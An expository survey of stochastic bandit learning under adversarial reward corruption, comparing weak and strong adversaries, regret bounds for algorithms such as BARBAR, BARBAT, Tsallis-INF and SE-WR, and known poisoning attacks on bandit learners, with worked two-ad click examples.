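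Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose policy regret as the remedy. It compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned by playing one fixed arm from the start, with the adversary reacting to those plays. They show that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory. If the adversary remembers only the last m rounds, a learner can achieve sublinear policy regret by repeating each chosen arm for a block of more than m rounds, though the bound is somewhat worse. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) treats an oblivious adversary as the case with no memory, in which ordinary regret is meaningful.

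A hard corruption budget avoids this problem because it also limits what the adversary could have done if the learner had played differently. Even if we measured policy regret in observed rewards, it would exceed the clean regret by at most twice the budget.

Some recent results still assume an oblivious adversary, at least for the true rewards. In *Adversarial Bandit Optimization with Globally Bounded Perturbations to Linear Losses*, Cheng, Hatano and Takimoto (2026) study a learner that picks a point from a convex set, such as a ball in d dimensions. Its loss is a linear function of the point plus a perturbation. The introduction rules out adversaries that react to past actions, but the formal protocol fixes only the linear functions in advance, so only the true losses are oblivious. The corruption is strong because the adversary chooses the perturbation after seeing the learner's action.

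If the perturbations total at most C, the regret bound is of order d√T + d√(TC) + dC, up to logarithmic factors, both in expectation and with high probability. Cheng and colleagues say that the oblivious assumption simplifies the high-probability proof because they no longer need to control the variance of the loss estimates. The high-probability bound looks less secure than the bound on expected regret, because one step of the proof (their Lemma 9) states a bound for every run that can hold only on average. For example, if the learner starts at the centre of a ball and its random steps all happen to be nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the loss changes, it sees losses close to zero and learns almost nothing.

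*Adversarial Bandit Optimization with Globally Bounded Perturbations to Convex Losses* (2026), by the same authors, extends the model to convex losses. The underlying losses are again fixed before play and the perturbation can depend on the action, but this time only the expected regret is bounded. Di and Gu describe a similar combination in work by Yang and colleagues (2020) on multi-armed bandits, where the clean rewards are fixed in advance and the adversary corrupts them after seeing the arm.

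## Why does choosing arms at random protect against an adversary that moves first?

Moving first hinders an adversary only if it can't predict the next arm. UCB and elimination choose arms by a fixed rule based on past observations, so the adversary can predict their choices. It can then corrupt only the arm that will be chosen, as in the attack on UCB described earlier, which makes C∞ equal to C. Liu and colleagues use this fact for linear bandits, and the argument holds for any set of arms.

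A weak adversary can therefore copy any strong adversary's attack on a deterministic learner with the same total corruption. Since a strong adversary can force regret of order KC, a weak one can force regret of order KC∞ on any deterministic learner.

A repaired version of elimination reaches this order. Lykouris and colleagues give the learner an upper bound on the budget and let it add C∞/n to an arm's confidence radius after n plays. A total change of C∞ can shift an average of n rewards by at most C∞/n, so the wider radius keeps the best arm from being eliminated. To drop an arm of gap Δ, the learner has to play it until C∞/n is small compared with Δ. This takes on the order of C∞/Δ extra plays, each adding Δ to the regret, so the extra regret per arm is on the order of C∞. The learner has to allow for the whole budget being used on any one of the K arms, so the total is on the order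 of KC∞.

In the two-ad example, a budget of 266 made ordinary elimination lose almost 100,000 clicks in a million rounds. With the wider intervals, the learner drops ad B after at most about 24,400 showings of each ad and loses about 2,440 clicks. The factor K hardly matters with two ads but matters a great deal with a hundred, and removing it requires random draws.

### How random draws dilute corruption

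Suppose the learner draws an arm with probability q in each of N rounds, and the adversary plans changes c₁, …, c_N to that arm's reward. A change reaches the learner only if the arm comes up, so on average the learner receives a fraction q of the planned total. But it also observes the arm only about qN times. The arm's average observed reward therefore shifts by about

q(c₁ + … + c_N) / (qN) = (c₁ + … + c_N) / N.

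A rarely drawn arm has few observations, which would make it easy to corrupt if the learner followed a fixed schedule. When the learner draws arms at random, most of the changes the adversary plans for that arm never reach the learner. The number of observations and the number of changes that reach the learner both scale with q, the probability of drawing the arm, so q cancels. The adversary therefore has to spread its budget over all N rounds instead of only the rounds in which the arm is played.

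Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and the learner pulls an arm with probability q = 0.01 in each, or about 100 times in all. To lower the arm's observed average by 0.5, the adversary has to plan a change of 0.5 in every round, for a total corruption of 5,000. Planning changes of 1 in half the rounds would give the same total. If the adversary knew the schedule of the 100 pulls, or saw each draw before acting, it could change the arm's reward only in the rounds when it is pulled, for a total of about 50.

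A weak adversary with a budget of 50 could shift an arm's average substantially only by unlikely luck. If it plans a change of 1 in each of 50 rounds, an average of 0.5 changes fall in rounds where the arm is pulled, which shifts the arm's average by 0.005. Shifting it by 0.05 takes five such rounds, and the chance of that is about 1 in 7,000.

Random choice is not enough by itself. ε-greedy and Thompson sampling both randomise, and both fail against the attacks of Xu and colleagues, which use no observations of the play. Dilution is weak early in the game because N is small. A budget of 50 can shift every arm's average by 0.5 over the first 100 rounds, however the learner draws. The learner also has to keep drawing arms that look bad and keep early false rewards from steering its choices for the rest of the game.

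### Elimination in layers

Lykouris and colleagues dilute the corruption by running a slow, cautious copy of elimination in only a small share of the rounds. In the simplest version, the learner knows the budget C∞ and, in each round, runs the slow copy with probability 1/C∞ and a fast copy otherwise. The slow copy receives about one unit of corruption on average, however large the budget. With probability at least 1 − δ, it receives at most ln(1/δ) + 3, or 7.6 for δ = 1%. It therefore needs only slightly wider confidence intervals, and the extra width doesn't depend on C∞.

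The fast copy uses ordinary confidence intervals and learns quickly, but the adversary can make it drop the best arm. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too. If the fast copy has no arms left, the learner plays one that the slow copy still keeps.

The full algorithm, the multi-layer active arm elimination race, runs about log₂ T copies, so that the learner need not know the budget. It runs layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ) and gives the small remaining probability to layer 1. For a million rounds and a budget of 1,000, the layers fare as follows:

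| Layer | Share of rounds | Expected rounds | Expected corruption received, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 500,000 | 500 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 31,250 | 31 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 977 | 1 |
| 15 | 1/32,768 | 31 | 0.03 |

When a layer eliminates an arm, all the faster layers eliminate it too. Here layer 10 is the first layer that receives about one unit of corruption or less, so its eliminations are reliable and eventually correct the mistakes of layers 1 to 9.

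The regret comes from the wait. The first reliable layer runs about once in C∞ rounds and takes the K arms in turn, so it plays a given bad arm about once in KC∞ rounds. It needs on the order of log T/Δ² plays to drop that arm, and meanwhile the faster layers may play the arm in every round. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of the order of

the sum over suboptimal arms of (KC∞ log(KT/δ) + log T)/Δ × log(KT/δ).

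Lykouris and colleagues also show that C∞ in each arm's term can be replaced with a smaller quantity, the maximum of the total corruption planned for that arm and the total planned for the best arm.

This bound is weak for moderate T because the budget multiplies its other factors. In the two-ad example with a million rounds, a budget of 266 and δ = 1%, the expression is about 1.9 million even without its constant, while always showing the worse ad would lose only 100,000. With a billion rounds and the 398 changes that make ordinary elimination fail at that length, the same expression is about 5.4 million, while ordinary elimination loses 100 million.

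*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same layers to ranked lists, where a user reads from the top and clicks the first attractive item. The paper's protocol lets the attacker see the displayed list before altering the feedback, yet its analysis uses the bound of log(1/δ) + 3 on the corruption that reaches the slow copy. An attacker that knows the algorithm can often tell from the list which copy is running and use its whole budget on the slow one. The bound therefore holds only if the attacker chooses its corruption before the learner picks the list.

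### BARBAR: no arm is ever dropped

Gupta and colleagues turn the budget from a factor into a separate term. Their algorithm, BARBAR, never eliminates an arm. Play consists of epochs, and the learner starts with an estimated gap of 1 for every arm. In epoch m it takes these steps:

1. For each arm i, set a target of n_i = λ/(estimated gap)² pulls, where λ is a logarithmic factor.
2. Make the epoch N_m = n₁ + … + n_K rounds long.
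3. In every round, draw arm i with probability n_i/N_m.
4. At the end, divide each arm's total observed reward by n_i to get its average, r_i.
5. Compute a cautious estimate of the best reward, r*, as the largest value of r_i minus 1/16 of the arm's old estimated gap.
6. Set each arm's new estimated gap to r* − r_i, or to 2^(−m) if that is larger.

The learner then discards the rewards and keeps only the estimated gaps. An arm with an estimated gap of 0.5 gets 4λ pulls in the next epoch, and an arm with an estimated gap of 0.1 gets 100λ. An arm that looks bad because of corruption still gets at least about λ pulls per epoch, so the learner can correct its estimate.

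With high probability, every arm's average satisfies

|r_i − μ_i| ≤ 2C_m/N_m + (old estimated gap of i)/16,

where μ_i is the arm's true mean and C_m is the largest total change planned for any one arm in the epoch. The last term covers ordinary noise. The corruption term is the same for every arm, however rarely the learner draws it, as in the dilution calculation.

One line of the proof uses the order of moves. For a given arm and round, let Y be 1 if the learner draws the arm and 0 otherwise, let q be the probability of drawing it, and let c be the planned change. The learner receives Yc, and its expected share is qc. The difference averages zero:

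E[(Y − q)c | past] = c × E[Y − q | past] = 0.

Here "past" includes the current round's clean rewards, which the adversary may see. The first equality takes c outside the expectation, which is valid only because the adversary fixed c before the draw. If c could depend on Y, the adversary could set c = 1 when Y = 1 and c = 0 otherwise, and the average would be q(1 − q) instead of zero.

The differences average zero, so they form a martingale, and a concentration inequality bounds their sum over the epoch. The variance in each round is at most q|c|, so the corruption that gets through is at most twice its expected amount plus a logarithmic term, which explains the 2 in 2C_m/N_m.

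This error causes regret when it makes a bad arm look good. An arm of gap Δ can look good only if the error is comparable to Δ, which requires C_m to be of order ΔN_m. The learner then pulls the arm at most about 4N_m times in the next epoch and loses Δ each time, for a total loss of order C_m. In each later epoch, the old error has an eighth of its previous influence on the estimated gaps, while the maximum number of pulls grows fourfold, so the bound on the damage halves.

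This reasoning applies to each arm separately, and the adversary can make all the other arms look good at once by lowering the best arm's reward. This is why the high-probability bound of Gupta and colleagues includes the term KC∞. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) describes the bound's additive form as a standard benchmark for corruption-robust bandits.

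The proof uses large constants. In the two-ad example with δ = 1%, λ is about 10,600, and the learner would still be showing both ads equally often after a million rounds. By then it would have lost about 50,000 clicks, even with no adversary. The bound describes how regret grows, and anyone using the algorithm would have to choose a much smaller λ.

### Removing the factor K

An example from Gupta and colleagues shows that BARBAR can actually incur the factor K in its bound. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. With ten arms, and counting rounds and rewards in multiples of λ, epoch 8 lasts about 16,400 rounds, and the learner spends nearly all of them on the good arm. Suppose the adversary sets that arm's reward to 0 throughout the epoch. All ten arms now look the same, so the learner pulls each of them 65,536 times in epoch 9. That epoch lasts ten times as long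 as it would have without corruption, and the learner loses about 590,000 in reward, or 36 times the adversary's budget.

The adversary gains so much because it controls the length of the next epoch. Gupta and colleagues found several kinds of extra knowledge that would let the learner prevent this control. For instance, if the learner knows the best arm's mean reward, it can stop any estimated gap from falling by more than half between epochs. Each epoch is then at most four times as long as the previous one, and the corruption term falls to the order of C∞. They left open whether a learner without such knowledge could achieve the same corruption term.

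BARBAT, the algorithm of Hu and Chen, fixes the length of epoch m in advance at about Kλ4^(m−1) rounds. Each arm gets its usual target number of pulls, except the arm with the best average in the previous epoch, which gets all the remaining pulls. In the example, epoch 8 now lasts about 164,000 rounds, so the adversary needs a budget ten times as large to erase the good arm's rewards. The learner still loses about 590,000 in the next epoch, but this is less than four times the budget. The ratio of loss to budget stays below about four for any number of arms.

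Giving the apparent best arm so many pulls is risky, because it may be the wrong arm. Hu and Chen therefore make the permitted probability of error smaller in each epoch, as the cost of an error grows. The expected regret is of order

C∞ + the sum over suboptimal arms of log T × log(KT)/Δ,

plus a term that depends on K and the smallest gap but not on T.

Hu and Chen present this as the solution to the open problem. However, a table in the policy-gradient paper by Liu and colleagues lists a corruption term of order C∞ for two 2021 papers, one by Liu et al. on cooperating learners and one by Xu and Li on combinatorial bandits. Hu and Chen's own table lists the same order for the first paper, with a corruption term of VC∞ for V cooperating learners, which is C∞ for a single learner. BARBAT improves the other term in that paper's bound, where each arm now contributes according to its own gap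 instead of the smallest one.

The policy-gradient paper itself removes a logarithm. It analyses SAMBA, an algorithm by Walton and Denisov that stores nothing except the sampling distribution. The arm with the highest probability is the leader. If the learner draws another arm and receives reward R, it multiplies that arm's probability by 1 + αR, where α is a step size, and takes the difference from the leader. If it draws the leader, it lowers the other arms' probabilities a little. On average, the probability p of a non-leading arm changes by

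α p² × (the arm's mean reward − the leader's mean reward),

so it rises only if the arm is better than the leader. A false reward enters the calculation once, in the round where it occurs, and later genuine rewards gradually undo its effect.

SAMBA's bound is of order K log T/Δ + C∞/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. Liu and colleagues call it asymptotically optimal, which is correct only if we treat the gap as a constant. With a gap of 0.1, the corruption term is ten times as large as BARBAT's. SAMBA's step size must also be below Δ/(μ* − Δ), where μ* is the best mean reward. This limit is 0.2 in the two-ad example, and the learner would need to know something about the gap to stay below it.

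### Tsallis-INF

The best bound comes from an algorithm that its inventors designed for a different purpose. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, wanted a learner with regret of order log T when rewards are random and √(KT) when they are arbitrary, without knowing which case it faces. Like EXP3, Tsallis-INF adds up importance-weighted loss estimates for each arm. Let L_i be the total for arm i. In round t, the learner draws arm i with probability

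p_i = t / (4(L_i − x)²),

where x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Here an arm's probability falls as the inverse square of its estimated loss, rather than exponentially as in EXP3. After t rounds without corruption, the estimated loss of an arm with gap Δ exceeds the best arm's by about Δt, so its probability is roughly 1/(4Δ²t). Summed over T rounds, these probabilities give about log T/(4Δ²) pulls of that arm and a regret of order log T/Δ.

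Importance weighting dilutes corruption in the same way as BARBAR's averages. Suppose the adversary plans to change an arm's reward by c, and the learner draws that arm with probability p. The arm's estimated total changes by c/p if the arm is drawn and not at all otherwise, so it changes by c on average, provided that the adversary fixed c before the draw. An adversary with a budget of C∞ can therefore give a bad arm a false lead of at most about 2C∞, by raising its rewards and lowering the best arm's in the same rounds. The best arm's true advantage of Δ per round offsets this lead after about 2C∞/Δ rounds, in which the learner loses about 2C∞. This argument is heuristic because it ignores the noise in the estimates, but it explains why neither K nor 1/Δ multiplies the budget.

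Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, give the proof in a general form. Let R be the pseudo-regret in observed rewards, and let p be the probability of arm i in round t. The sums below run over all rounds and all suboptimal arms. Two inequalities hold:

R ≤ B × Σ √(p/t) + D,

R ≥ Σ Δp − 2C∞.

The first holds for any rewards at all, with B = 5/4 and D a smaller term. The second holds because Σ Δp is the regret in clean rewards, and corruption can change the learner's reward and the best arm's reward by at most C∞ each. Doubling the first inequality and subtracting the second gives

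R ≤ Σ (2B√(p/t) − Δp) + 2C∞ + 2D.

The expression in brackets is at most B²/(Δt) for any value of p. The sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T, so R is at most about B² log T/Δ for each suboptimal arm, plus 2C∞ + 2D. For large budgets, weighting the two inequalities differently gives a better bound, of order √(C∞ × Σ log T/Δ), where the sum is over the suboptimal arms.

Masoudian and Seldin restate Zimmert and Seldin's theorem with all the constants, so we can apply it to the two ads. With a million rounds and a budget of 266, the regret in observed rewards is at most about 1,520. Adding 2C∞ to convert to clean rewards gives a bound of about 2,050 clicks. This bound holds on average against every weak adversary with that budget, whereas ordinary elimination lost almost 100,000 clicks.

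Masoudian and Seldin also reduce the logarithm, from 13.8 to 9.2 in this example. The improvement is larger when the adversary can corrupt a nearly constant share of all rewards.

The theorem assumes only one best arm. Zimmert and Seldin saw no harm from ties for best arm in their experiments and suspected that only the proof needed the assumption. Hu and Chen list a 2024 result by Jin and colleagues that achieves the same bound without this assumption.

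Hu and Chen also object that algorithms of this type solve an optimisation problem in every round. For ordinary arms, this only requires finding the number x, which takes little computation. The objection is stronger when the learner picks several arms at once or can update its choices only a few times during play.

### How close these bounds are to the limit

The table gives the bounds on clean regret against a weak adversary, omitting constants and terms that don't grow with T or the budget. Sums run over the suboptimal arms, and Δ_min is the smallest gap.

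| Algorithm | Corruption term | Other terms | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination with wider intervals | KC∞ | Σ log T/Δ | known bound on the budget |
| Multi-layer elimination | KC∞ log² T × Σ 1/Δ | Σ log² T/Δ | none |
| BARBAR | KC∞ | Σ log² T/Δ | none |
| BARBAT | C∞ | Σ log² T/Δ | none |
| SAMBA | C∞/Δ_min | K log T/Δ_min | step size small enough for the gap |
| Tsallis-INF | C∞ | Σ log T/Δ | one best arm |

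The lower bound of order C∞ holds even if the learner knows the budget and chooses arms at random. In the coin-toss construction of Gupta and colleagues, one arm gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The adversary swaps both rewards in the same round, so it doesn't need to know which arm the learner will pick.

The square-root bound for Tsallis-INF is consistent with this, even though √C∞ grows more slowly than C∞, because it measures regret in observed rewards rather than clean ones. In the construction, both arms' observed rewards average 1/2, so the learner loses nothing by guessing. Its losses in the genuine rounds are cancelled by gains in the swapped rounds, which clean rewards don't include.

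Even when regret is measured in observed rewards, the square root applies only to pseudo-regret. Lykouris and colleagues prove that for any learner whose pseudo-regret is of order log T/Δ without corruption, some adversary can make the learner's realized regret at least of order C∞ with constant probability. Both results can hold because good runs can offset bad ones in pseudo-regret.

The same square root appears in linear bandits. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) studies algorithms of the same family as Tsallis-INF and also counts the corrupted losses in the regret. It proves that for some problems with large budgets, every learner has regret of at least the order of √(C∞/Δ_min) or √T, whichever is smaller.

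## What changes when the adversary sees the chosen arm?

A strong adversary changes the reward after the learner draws an arm, so it only needs to act in rounds where its target arm comes up. In the earlier example, where the learner pulls an arm with probability q = 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds, a strong adversary needs a total corruption of about 50, instead of 5,000, to lower the arm's observed average by 0.5.

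The two totals differ by a factor of 1/q. If the learner pulls an arm n times in N rounds, a weak adversary can usually shift the arm's average by only about C∞/N, while a strong adversary can shift it by C/n. A strong adversary therefore needs little corruption to falsify the average of a rarely pulled arm, just as it would if the learner followed a fixed schedule.

### What happens to the dilution proof

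BARBAR's guarantee relies on the equation E[(Y − q)c | past] = 0, which no longer holds once the adversary's change c can depend on whether the learner draws the arm (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). In the example, the adversary lowers the reward by 0.5 at each pull, so the average (counting a reduction as positive) is now

E[(Y − q)c | past] = q × (1 − q) × 0.5 = 0.00495,

which adds up to 49.5 over 10,000 rounds. The inequality of Gupta and colleagues limits the corruption that reaches the learner to 2q times the total, plus a logarithmic term. For a total of 50, the first part would be 1, but in fact all 50 units reach the learner.

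We can restore the equation by describing the adversary by its list of planned changes, which contains a reduction of 0.5 for this arm in every round. Each entry is set before the draw, so the average is zero again and the proof holds. But the proof then limits the damage in terms of the list's total, which is 5,000. Theorems about weak adversaries therefore remain true for strong ones if C∞ means the list's total, but they are of little use to a learner that knows only that the changes the adversary actually makes will total at most 50.

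Importance weighting is also more vulnerable when the adversary sees the chosen arm. If the learner draws an arm with probability p, each unit of a weak adversary's budget shifts the arm's estimated total by 1 on average. A strong adversary uses its budget only when the learner draws the arm, so each unit shifts the estimate by 1/p.

A strong adversary can cause regret of roughly C/q, where q is the probability that the learner pulls the best arm. Suppose the adversary lowers that arm's reward by Δ whenever the learner pulls it, so that the arm looks no better than a rival. This uses qΔ of the adversary's budget per round on average, so the budget lasts for C/(qΔ) rounds. The learner loses almost Δ in each of them, or about C/q in total. A weak adversary uses Δ of its budget in every round, so the same plan causes regret of only about C∞.

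For example, suppose the learner runs ε-greedy on the two ads and picks at random in 2% of rounds, so it shows ad A in 1% of rounds even when A looks worse. With a budget of 266, a strong adversary can hide A's advantage of 0.1 for 2,660 showings of A, which take about 266,000 rounds. The learner loses about 26,300 clicks, roughly 100 times the budget. A weak adversary with the same budget can hide this advantage for only 2,660 rounds.

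### How small a budget is enough

Algorithms with low regret make q very small because they rarely pull arms that look bad. UCB pulls such an arm on the order of log T times in T rounds, so q is about log T/T on average. C/q then reaches T when C is only of order log T.

Jun and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an adversary that knows the arms' mean rewards. If the adversary erases every click on A, the learner faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the mean reward is 0 for A and 0.5 for B. A learner with regret R in this problem shows A 2R times, and the adversary erases an average of 0.6 clicks per showing, or 1.2R in total. The lower a learner's regret without corruption, the fewer clicks the adversary has to erase to mislead it. For elimination, R is about 221, which gives the 266 erased clicks of the original example. The argument doesn't depend on how the learner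 picks its arms, so it also applies to randomised learners.

Later papers assume the adversary knows less, or find attacks that need a smaller corruption budget. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) considers an adversary that knows neither the mean rewards nor the learner's algorithm. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) looks for the smallest budget that works against particular algorithms. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) studies attacks on learners such as EXP3 that make no assumption about how rewards arise. In each case below, the adversary makes the learner pick an arm the adversary chose in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

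| Learner | Order of the budget that suffices | Source |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | √(log T) | Zuo |
| Thompson sampling | √(log T) | Zuo |
| ε-greedy, with ε_t proportional to 1/t | log T | Jun and colleagues |
| Any algorithm with O(log T) regret | log T | Liu and Shroff |
| EXP3 | √T or T^(3/4), depending on the rewards | Ma and Zhou |

Zuo also proves lower bounds of the same order for the first three rows, up to log log T factors. The bound is higher for ε-greedy because its exploration ignores the rewards. It pulls each arm on the order of log T times however bad the arm looks, and the adversary has to corrupt the reward each time. Thompson sampling also picks at random, but its choices depend on the observed averages, so it hardly ever pulls an arm with a very low average.

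The adversary can keep its total change to order √(log T) only if single changes can be very large. In a million rounds, UCB's confidence radius after one showing is √(2 log T), or about 5.3. To keep the learner from choosing an ad again after one showing, the adversary would have to report a reward of about −5, which would be obviously fake because click counts can't be negative. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) makes this objection to attacks that use large changes. If observed rewards have to stay between 0 and 1, the total change needed against UCB is of order log T again. In the two-ad example, it was about 67 clicks.

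The same paper argues that the usual strong adversary is unrealistic in two other ways. This adversary can alter the reward in every round, which real attackers often can't do. But it can alter only the reward of the arm just played, while an attacker with fake accounts could invent feedback for any arm.

Liu and Shroff's result for any algorithm needs some care because a guarantee of O(log T) regret normally assumes that each arm's mean stays fixed. In their attack, the size of the changes depends on the attacker's own estimates, so the observed means drift while those estimates settle. In their simulations with two arms and 100,000 rounds, their attack changed the rewards by slightly more in total than Jun and colleagues' attack did against ε-greedy, and by much more against UCB.

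Liu and Shroff also study an adversary that acts even later. A news site might collect clicks all day and update its algorithm at night, so an adversary could see the whole day's choices and rewards before altering any of the rewards. In 1,000 simulations, each with five arms and 1,000 rounds, the adversary tried to make the learner pick the worst arm in the next round and always succeeded. Measured by Euclidean norm, the changes were less than 10% of the rewards for ε-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB.

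*Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) lists further attacks on linear bandits, learning-to-rank problems and contextual bandits, in which the learner receives some information about each visitor before choosing an arm.

### Why every learner can lose on the order of KC

The attacks above exploit algorithms that explore little. A learner can protect itself by exploring more, but it doesn't know which arm the adversary will hide. The probabilities of the K arms add up to 1, so the learner can't draw every arm with probability above 1/K. If the hidden arm has q = 1/K, the estimate C/q becomes KC.

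Wang and colleagues prove that a strong adversary can force regret of this order on any learner if T is greater than KC. In the published version of their paper, they credit the bound to earlier work on linear bandits by Bogunovic and colleagues (2021).

The proof uses K problems. In each, one arm always gives a reward of ε and the others always give 0, and the problems differ only in which arm is the good one. Whenever the learner pulls the good arm, the adversary changes the reward from ε to 0. Its corruption budget C lets it do this C/ε times. Until the budget runs out, the learner sees only zeros, whichever problem it faces.

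With K = 10, C = 20 and ε = 0.5, the adversary can hide the good arm for 40 pulls. Suppose a learner with a fixed rule sees only zeros for 200 rounds. It can pull at most five arms 40 times or more, so at least five arms get fewer than 40 pulls. If the good arm is one of these, the adversary can hide it for all 200 rounds without using up its budget, so the learner does see only zeros. The learner then pulls other arms, whose rewards are 0.5 lower, in more than 160 rounds, so its regret is at least 80.

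In general, the adversary keeps this up for KC/(2ε) rounds. Some arm then has at most C/ε pulls, and if it is the good one, the regret is at least

ε × (KC/(2ε) − C/ε) = (K/2 − 1) × C.

The value of ε cancels because a smaller ε means each wrong pull adds less regret, but the adversary can hide the arm for proportionally longer. With two arms the formula gives zero, and the earlier lower bound of order C applies instead.

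Random draws don't avoid this. In any run of 200 zeros, at most four arms get more than 40 pulls, so at least six get 40 or fewer. If we choose the good arm at random before play, the regret is at least 80 with probability at least 0.6. The same bound must therefore hold for at least one fixed choice of good arm.

The adversary lists the same corruptions in every round, −0.5 for the good arm and 0 for the others, and doesn't react to the learner except to stop when its budget runs out. But C∞ counts 0.5 in every round, even when the learner pulls another arm, so a weak adversary with C∞ = 20 can hide the good arm for only 40 rounds, rather than until the learner has pulled it 40 times. The learner loses at most 20 in that time. With a hundred arms, that limit is still 20, but the strong adversary can force a regret of at least 980.

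### A defence for a known budget

A learner that knows an upper bound on C can keep its regret close to this limit. The algorithm is elimination with wider confidence intervals, which Lykouris and colleagues proposed for weak adversaries. Wang and colleagues show that it also works against strong ones, and call it SE-WR, for successive elimination with wide confidence radius. The learner pulls each surviving arm once per pass. After N passes, it gives every arm the radius

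r = √(log(2KT/δ)/N) + C/N,

where δ is the permitted probability of failure, and drops any arm whose average is more than 2r below the highest average.

The best arm survives because, with high probability, every observed average is within r of the true mean. The first part of the radius covers random variation in the clean rewards, which is the same as it would be without an adversary, and C/N is the most that the adversary can shift an average of N rewards. If the best mean is μ*, the best arm's average is then at least μ* − r, and every other arm's average is at most μ* + r. The best arm is therefore never more than 2r behind, so the learner never drops it.

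This argument doesn't depend on when the adversary made its changes or what it knew. SE-WR's schedule is predictable, so it never benefited from dilution, and its guarantee has the same form against both kinds of adversary.

The regret bound follows from the time it takes to drop the other arms. The learner drops an arm of gap Δ at the latest when 4r is less than Δ. It is enough for each of the two parts of 4r to fall below Δ/2. This takes about 64 log(2KT/δ)/Δ² pulls for the first part and 8C/Δ for the second. Each pull costs Δ, so the arm adds at most about

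64 log(2KT/δ)/Δ + 8C

to the regret. Adding up the arms, and choosing δ = K/T for expected regret, gives O(Σ log T/Δ + KC), where the sum runs over the suboptimal arms. The original analysis by Lykouris and colleagues had C/Δ instead of C for each arm, which is ten times as much when the gap is 0.1.

In the example with ten arms, the rewards aren't random, so we can leave out the first part of the radius. The learner drops the nine bad arms when the good arm's observed average exceeds 2C/N, which means its observed total exceeds 40. If the adversary erases the first 40 payments, the learner drops the bad arms after 121 passes and has lost about 545. If the adversary does nothing, the learner drops them after 81 passes and has still lost about 365. So most of the loss comes from precautions the learner takes whether or not anyone attacks.

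These precautions also explain why SE-WR doesn't contradict the attack results. Wang and colleagues state the general rule that a strong adversary with a budget of order R can cause linear regret for a learner whose regret without corruption is R. In problems like this one, SE-WR's regret without corruption is at least of order KC, so the rule doesn't imply that a budget of C is enough to cause linear regret.

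Some attack papers draw broader conclusions than this allows. Liu and Shroff say their attack shows that no good bandit algorithm can survive online poisoning, and Zuo writes that sublinear regret is impossible against a strong adversary. Both refer to learners that have low regret without corruption and face a budget they weren't designed to handle. A learner that knows the budget has sublinear regret whenever KC is sublinear.

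### Does choosing at random still help?

Wang and colleagues write in their preprint that an adversary that sees the chosen arm makes randomised strategies "invalid", and give EXP3 and BARBAR as examples. In one passage of the published version, they write "less effective" instead. The milder wording is more accurate, because random choice fails in some algorithms and not in others.

BARBAR does fail against a strong adversary, because it pulls an arm with an estimated gap of 0.5 only about 4λ times in each epoch, however long the epoch is. If the adversary erases every click on ad A, A's estimated gap stays near 0.5, and the adversary erases about 2.4λ clicks per epoch. The number of epochs grows only like log T, so the adversary erases few clicks in total, yet the learner shows B in almost all of the later rounds. A weak adversary would have to plan the same change in every round, so C∞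 would be about 0.6T.

The layers of Lykouris and colleagues also fail against an adversary that sees the learner's choice. As in the version for ranked lists, the adversary can often tell from that choice which copy of elimination is running, and can save its budget for the slow one.

EXP3's guarantee for observed rewards still holds, because it covers any list of rewards that exists before the draw. Ma and Zhou's attack relies on this guarantee. Their adversary fixes a rule for every arm and round before play begins, and applies it only to the arm that the learner draws. The altered rewards make the arm the adversary promotes the best one, so EXP3 learns to play it. The attack's budget is of order √T if the promoted arm's reward always stays a fixed distance above the minimum, and T^(3/4) in general.

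The step from observed to clean regret fails against a strong adversary. Against a weak adversary, the two differ by at most 2C∞. A strong adversary can change the learner's rewards by at most C, but regret also counts what the best arm would have given in rounds when the learner pulled another arm. The adversary can lower those rewards in the list without adding to C, so EXP3 can have low observed regret and very large clean regret.

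A minimum amount of exploration puts a limit on this. Suppose every arm always has a probability of at least q, and the list changes the best arm's rewards by a total of L. The adversary then pays at least qL on average, so with a budget of C, L can't average more than C/q. Now let EXP3 draw an arm uniformly at random with probability γ in each round, which makes q at least γ/K. Its expected clean regret is at most of the order of

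√(KT log K) + γT + KC/γ.

The middle term is the regret from exploring, and the last is the corruption that doesn't count against the adversary's budget. If the learner knows C and KC is below T, it can choose γ = √(KC/T), which makes both terms equal to √(KCT). This guarantees a randomised learner sublinear regret against a strong adversary, as long as KC is sublinear in T. Wang and colleagues prove a bound of similar order, √(KT(log T + C)), for a version of SE-WR that stops eliminating arms after a set number of pulls.

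The guarantee is weak in the two-ad example. With a million rounds and a budget of 266, it allows a loss of about 48,000 clicks, while elimination with wider intervals loses at most about 2,440.

A randomised learner can use wider intervals too. The term C/N depends only on how often the learner has pulled the arm, which it can count. If SE-WR shuffled the arms before each pass, its proof would not change. Randomized Phased Elimination applies wider thresholds to random draws in linear bandits. Yang and colleagues (2020) correct the importance-weighted estimates of an EXP3-like algorithm, and Ma and Zhou note that this restores sublinear regret under attack. When the budget is unknown, Wang and colleagues use random draws to choose between copies of their algorithm, and they prove a guarantee against the strong adversary.

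So a strong adversary removes the dilution, and every proof that multiplies the planned corruption by the probability of drawing the arm fails. Guarantees still hold if they are based on the pulls actually made or if they keep every arm's probability high enough. But random draws can no longer bring the corruption term below order KC, and SE-WR reaches that order without them. Ben-David and colleagues' theorem about adaptive offline adversaries is similar, although it concerns a different kind of game.

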